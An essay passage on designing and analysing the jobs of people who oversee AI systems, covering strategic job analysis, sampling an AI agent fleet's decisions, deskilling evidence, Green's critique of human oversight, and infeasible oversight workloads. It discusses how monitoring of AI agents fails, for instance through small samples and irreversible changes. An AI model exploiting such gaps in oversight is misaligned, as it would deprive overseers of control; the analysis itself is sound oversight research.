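A nominal role can also make things worse by reassuring people. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI tool to plan treatment, but only one has doctors review the plans. It asks whether the doctors add something or merely persuade patients to trust the AI. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims, and a doctor's signature on the letters lowers the share of people who appeal from 8% to 5%. If every appeal would have succeeded, 30 fewer people recover their money. The doctor would have to catch about 30 of the 1,000 errors just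 to offset that loss.

An employer that values accountability or a chance to appeal should therefore design the job for that purpose and describe it accurately. If 12 of the bank's 240 applicants appealed each day, the recruiter could give each of them 30 minutes. That is enough to read the CV, phone the applicant and write down her reasons, which is much more than she can do for them now. The other 228 would not benefit, so the bank would still need to check a random sample of their applications, and it could no longer tell them that a recruiter had reviewed the decision.

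## What if AI changes the job, or makes it impossible to do?

Job analysis usually assumes that the job will not change. CPS HR's *Future-Oriented Job Analysis* (2015), a presentation for personnel staff, calls the result a snapshot. But the bank may replace its AI system every few months, and each new model may make different mistakes or take over a step that the recruiter used to do. In the worst case, a new system makes so many decisions so quickly that nobody could oversee it as the bank's policy requires.

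### Strategic job analysis

The psychologists Benjamin Schneider and Andrea Konz published a method for changing jobs, strategic job analysis, in 1989. Gast and Vaughn (2012), in *Strategic Job Analysis*, suggest it for occupations in transition and for jobs that new technology is about to change. It has four steps:

1. The analyst does an ordinary job analysis of the present job, with tasks, KSAOs and ratings.
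2. Job holders and supervisors meet people who know what is coming, such as planners and engineers, and discuss how it will affect the job.
3. The group revises the task list and rates the tasks and KSAOs again, this time for the job they expect.
4. The analyst compares the two sets of ratings to find out what the employer should start hiring or training for.

In *Selection of the Next Generation of Air Traffic Control Specialists*, Broach (2013) made a forecast of this kind for the US Federal Aviation Administration. He asked what airport tower controllers would need in 2018, when the 30 largest airports were due to have five new software tools. The tools would recommend runways, taxi routes and departure sequences. Controllers would accept, reject or modify each recommendation and remain responsible for safety, so they would partly become overseers.

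Broach concluded that the controllers' tasks would stay the same overall, although they would carry them out differently at the screen. Comparing only the two task lists would therefore have shown almost no change. But he expected 14 aptitudes to become more important, including sustained attention and recovering from interruptions. He also identified two new ones, an appropriate disposition to trust automation and skill at navigating computer interfaces.

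There is little evidence that such forecasts come true. Broach's forecast depended on engineers delivering reliable tools on time, which no analysis of controllers' work could establish. *Using Task Inventories to Forecast Skills and Abilities* (Arvey, Salas and Gialluca, 1992) tested a different part of the method, predicting the skills a job requires from its tasks. It based its predictions on ratings from 371 skilled tradespeople and checked them on another 248. The predictions were useful, but everyone in the study held an existing job, so the result supports inferring skills from a known list of future tasks, not predicting the list. *Future‐Oriented Job Analysis* (Landis, Fogli and Goldberg, 1998) describes using a similar procedure for new entry-level jobs at an insurance company, which at least shows that it can be used in practice.

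A later variant makes the forecasts easier to check by adding dates. In HumRRO's *Job Analysis 2.0*, a study of architects by an American research organisation, experts estimated the year in which each forecast would come true. For AI oversight, months would be more useful than years. The bank could ask its experts in which month they expect the system to start contacting applicants without approval, then compare their answers with what happens.

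### From checking every output to sampling

Suppose the bank plans to replace its system with 20 AI agents that read applications, write to applicants and arrange interviews. The agents will make 3,000 decisions a day between them. If each recruiter reviewed 60 decisions a day, the bank would need 50 recruiters to review them all, but it plans to keep one, who will check a sample.

Her first task used to be comparing each applicant's CV with the job requirements. The new task statement might be "Check a random sample of each agent's decisions against the original CVs, to estimate its error rate and decide whether the agent can continue." The table shows how the experts' ratings of importance might change.

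| KSAO | Now | Expected | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which qualifications satisfy a job requirement | 5 | 5 | She still needs the right answer for every case in the sample |
| The errors this system tends to make | 5 | 5 | Equally important, but she has to learn new errors with each model |
| Interpreting differences between rates | 3 | 5 | Most errors are in cases she never sees |
| Choosing a sample | 0 | 5 | A convenient sample could leave out the worst agent |
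| When to suspend the system | 4 | 5 | This becomes her main way to prevent harm |

If 2% of the decisions are wrong, the agents make 300 errors in a five-day week. Her sample of 300 decisions will contain about six of them. Correcting those six does little good, so the value of her work now depends on what she infers about the other 294 errors and what she does about them.

Her inferences will be rough, because six errors in 300 decisions are consistent with a true rate from about 0.9% to 4.3%. She also sees only 15 decisions a week from each agent. She will almost certainly see an error within a week if one agent starts getting 20% of its decisions wrong, but if its error rate rises only to 5%, she has a 46% chance of seeing none that week (0.95¹⁵).

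In the bank's original analysis, the panel's vote fell just short of making the interpretation of rates an essential KSAO. If the bank had dropped this KSAO from the training course, its recruiter would be unprepared for the new job. The bank should therefore repeat the ratings whenever it installs a new model, gives the agents new permissions or changes the caseload, at least for the tasks the change affects.

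### What occupational databases leave out

Employers might want a standard description that somebody else keeps up to date. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) examines 19 studies of how AI affects work, to recommend what O\*NET should publish on the subject. Sixteen of them used O\*NET data. Researchers often scored AI's effect on each task and then combined the scores for an occupation. In one well-known study, a task counted as exposed to AI if a language model could at least halve the time it takes.

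Putka and colleagues found that most of the studies focused on tasks and made little use of psychologists' research on job performance. That research also covers contextual performance, such as helping colleagues, which they expect AI to affect less. The studies may therefore overstate how much of a job AI can do. They also warn that adding up separate tasks can miss how the tasks depend on one another. This dependence matters a great deal in oversight. For example, when AI reads the CVs, a recruiter saves time but is less likely to notice that it misread one, and a study might count only the time saved.

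They propose 16 new indices, most of which distinguish automation, where AI acts without human approval, from augmentation, where it assists people who remain fully responsible for the decisions. The indices would measure how far AI can supply the knowledge for a job or help perform it, but not how much work it takes to check the AI. The indices also leave out motivation, which is less clearly relevant to AI than to people. But motivation can matter a lot for the person checking the AI, as the tutors' boredom suggested.

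O\*NET's descriptors cover some features of oversight, such as the consequences of an error, freedom to make decisions and the degree of automation. But many people in the recruiter's occupation may not oversee any AI, and the descriptors don't cover which errors a particular model makes or whether an override takes effect. The analyst would still have to write the oversight tasks herself.

### Language models as job analysts

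Putka and colleagues would produce the ratings by prompting several language models and combining their answers. They argue that one human expert rarely knows enough about both the job and AI, and that averaging several experts' ratings doesn't supply the knowledge they all lack. A language model may contain some knowledge of both. Using models to rate more than 800 occupations is also much cheaper than using people.

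Using several models helps only with errors they don't share, as with the developer who compared two agents' answers. If five models each misjudge 20% of tasks independently, a majority will be wrong about 6% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it will be wrong 20% of the time. Putka and colleagues suggest comparing an index with similar indices or expert ratings, but they acknowledge that the experts' ratings have gaps too.

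For a single oversight job, a language model could save the analyst a lot of time by transcribing interviews and drafting task statements. It could also compare the task list with the vendor's instructions and the record of past faults, which might reveal a task the recruiters overlooked.

The main danger is that a model given only the bank's policy will write a fluent description of the job in the policy. Nothing in the policy would show that the recruiter starts with the system's summary and seldom opens the CV. A nominal role could then have a convincing job analysis even though nobody had observed the work. The analyst can test the model as she would test people, by adding invented tasks and checking whether it rates them as part of the job. But the model's ratings shouldn't count as evidence that anyone does the work.

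### Loss of skill

An overseer can also lose the KSAOs she was hired for. Bainbridge's warning about lost practice applies to the recruiter too. Once the agents make most of the screening judgments, she may get worse at recognising when they are wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI detection tool. They compared procedures done without the tool in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6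 to 10.5).

Zhou points out that the study was observational and that the patients in the two periods differed, for example in the share of women. The researchers adjusted for such differences but did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what doctors find. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they saw the decline among most of the doctors, but Zhou says there were too few procedures to analyse each doctor separately.

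*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) about the study, offers a different interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors may practise that part less and pay more attention to others. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. That is not very reassuring for oversight, because an overseer's job consists largely of using those abilities. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

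A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors, who were followed through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of procedures before the AI period and 30.0% after it. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. There is also some evidence that AI can help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six doctors, those who trained with AI later performed better on their own.

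Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. An overseer works with AI every day, so the Polish study is closer to her situation, although the Norwegian study has the stronger design. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence on the question only in the Polish study.

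Employers can act before the answer is clear. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate measures of performance with and without it. The bank could have its recruiter screen applications unaided for two hours a week. It probably couldn't detect a gradual decline by testing only her. It would need about 290 seeded errors in each of two tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of errors she catches. Several employers could pool their results, or the bank could schedule the practice as a precaution.

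### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Practice and training help only if somebody could do the job well. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that this is true of much of the oversight that governments require. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Some of them restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some emphasise human discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

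Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide any of these protections. Police in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges disagreed with risk assessment algorithms, but often to detain people the algorithms had recommended releasing. Training can reduce people's tendency to defer to automation but does not eliminate it.

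His other argument is that ineffective oversight can do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. Officials can adopt a doubtful system because a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Punishing the investigators left the decision to use the system unexamined.

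Green accepts that better design might improve oversight but doubts that it can solve the problem. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which he considers harder than predicting. He also argues that even perfect oversight would not make an unjust use of an algorithm acceptable, and could make that use harder to oppose.

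Under his alternative, institutional oversight, an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency asks whether the use is unacceptable in principle, how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also needs experiments showing that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The experiments could start with laypeople and then use the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body then reviews the justification and decides whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

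There are several replies to Green. Sterz and colleagues ask when oversight is effective, which leaves open the possibility that some roles work even if many don't. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Checking a prediction also isn't always harder than making one. A recruiter might predict job performance less accurately than the software and still see that it misread a CV, because she has the original.

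Others accept much of the criticism but want to reform oversight. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers can't simply be trusted. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for testing overseers' performance.

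Green's general conclusion about people's ability to oversee AI seems too broad, since it covers both a doctor who signs a denial in seconds and a clerk who has eleven minutes and the full file. But he is right to make the agency prove that oversight works before relying on it. His alternative needs evidence too, because an agency could decide to buy the system first and write its justification afterward. A job analysis could supply some of that evidence by showing what the overseer would have to do and how long it would take.

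### When nobody could meet the specification

Suppose the company whose employee oversees five AI agents expands to 200 agents. Together, the agents make 40 changes to its database every minute, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. The company would need 80 people working without a break to check them all. If the changes also take effect immediately and nobody can reverse them, even 80 people checking afterwards couldn't prevent any of the harm. Hiring a more attentive overseer would not help, so the analyst has to recommend something else.

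| Recommendation | At the company | What the analyst has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the work | Hold each permanent change for an hour, so that someone can cancel it | Whether the business can wait, and who looks during the hour |
| Add tools | Have another model select the 1% of changes that look most harmful | How many harmful changes it misses |
| Split the role | One person checks the selected changes, another samples the rest, and a third responds to alerts | Who may stop the agents, and who covers absences |
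| Don't rely on the role | Limit the agents to changes that the company can undo | Whether anyone still counts the overseer as a safeguard |

The company will probably need to combine these. The extra model would pass on 24 changes an hour, which would take 48 minutes to read. One person could just about manage that between breaks. But if the model selects 70% of the harmful changes and she recognises 80% of those, together they would stop only 56%. Even if she made no mistakes, they would stop no more than 70%. The company would therefore gain more from a better model, or from fewer permanent changes, than from training her further.

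*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends varying oversight with the stakes, so that a person takes part in decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. The company could require approval before an agent deletes a customer's record, but check only a sample of its postcode corrections. The analyst would then recalculate the workload for the decisions that still need a person.

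If none of this makes the job feasible, the analyst should report that the company can't rely on the role to prevent harm. The report should state which task fails, how much time it requires, how much time is available, and what harm nobody would prevent. It should go to someone who can restrict or withdraw the agents, since the overseer's manager may have promised that the oversight works. If the law requires effective oversight, the company has to change the system or stop using it, because appointing someone to an impossible job would not make the oversight effective.

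The analyst should also date the finding and record which model and workload it covers. A later system that makes fewer permanent changes might be possible to oversee, while a faster one could make a currently workable role impossible.
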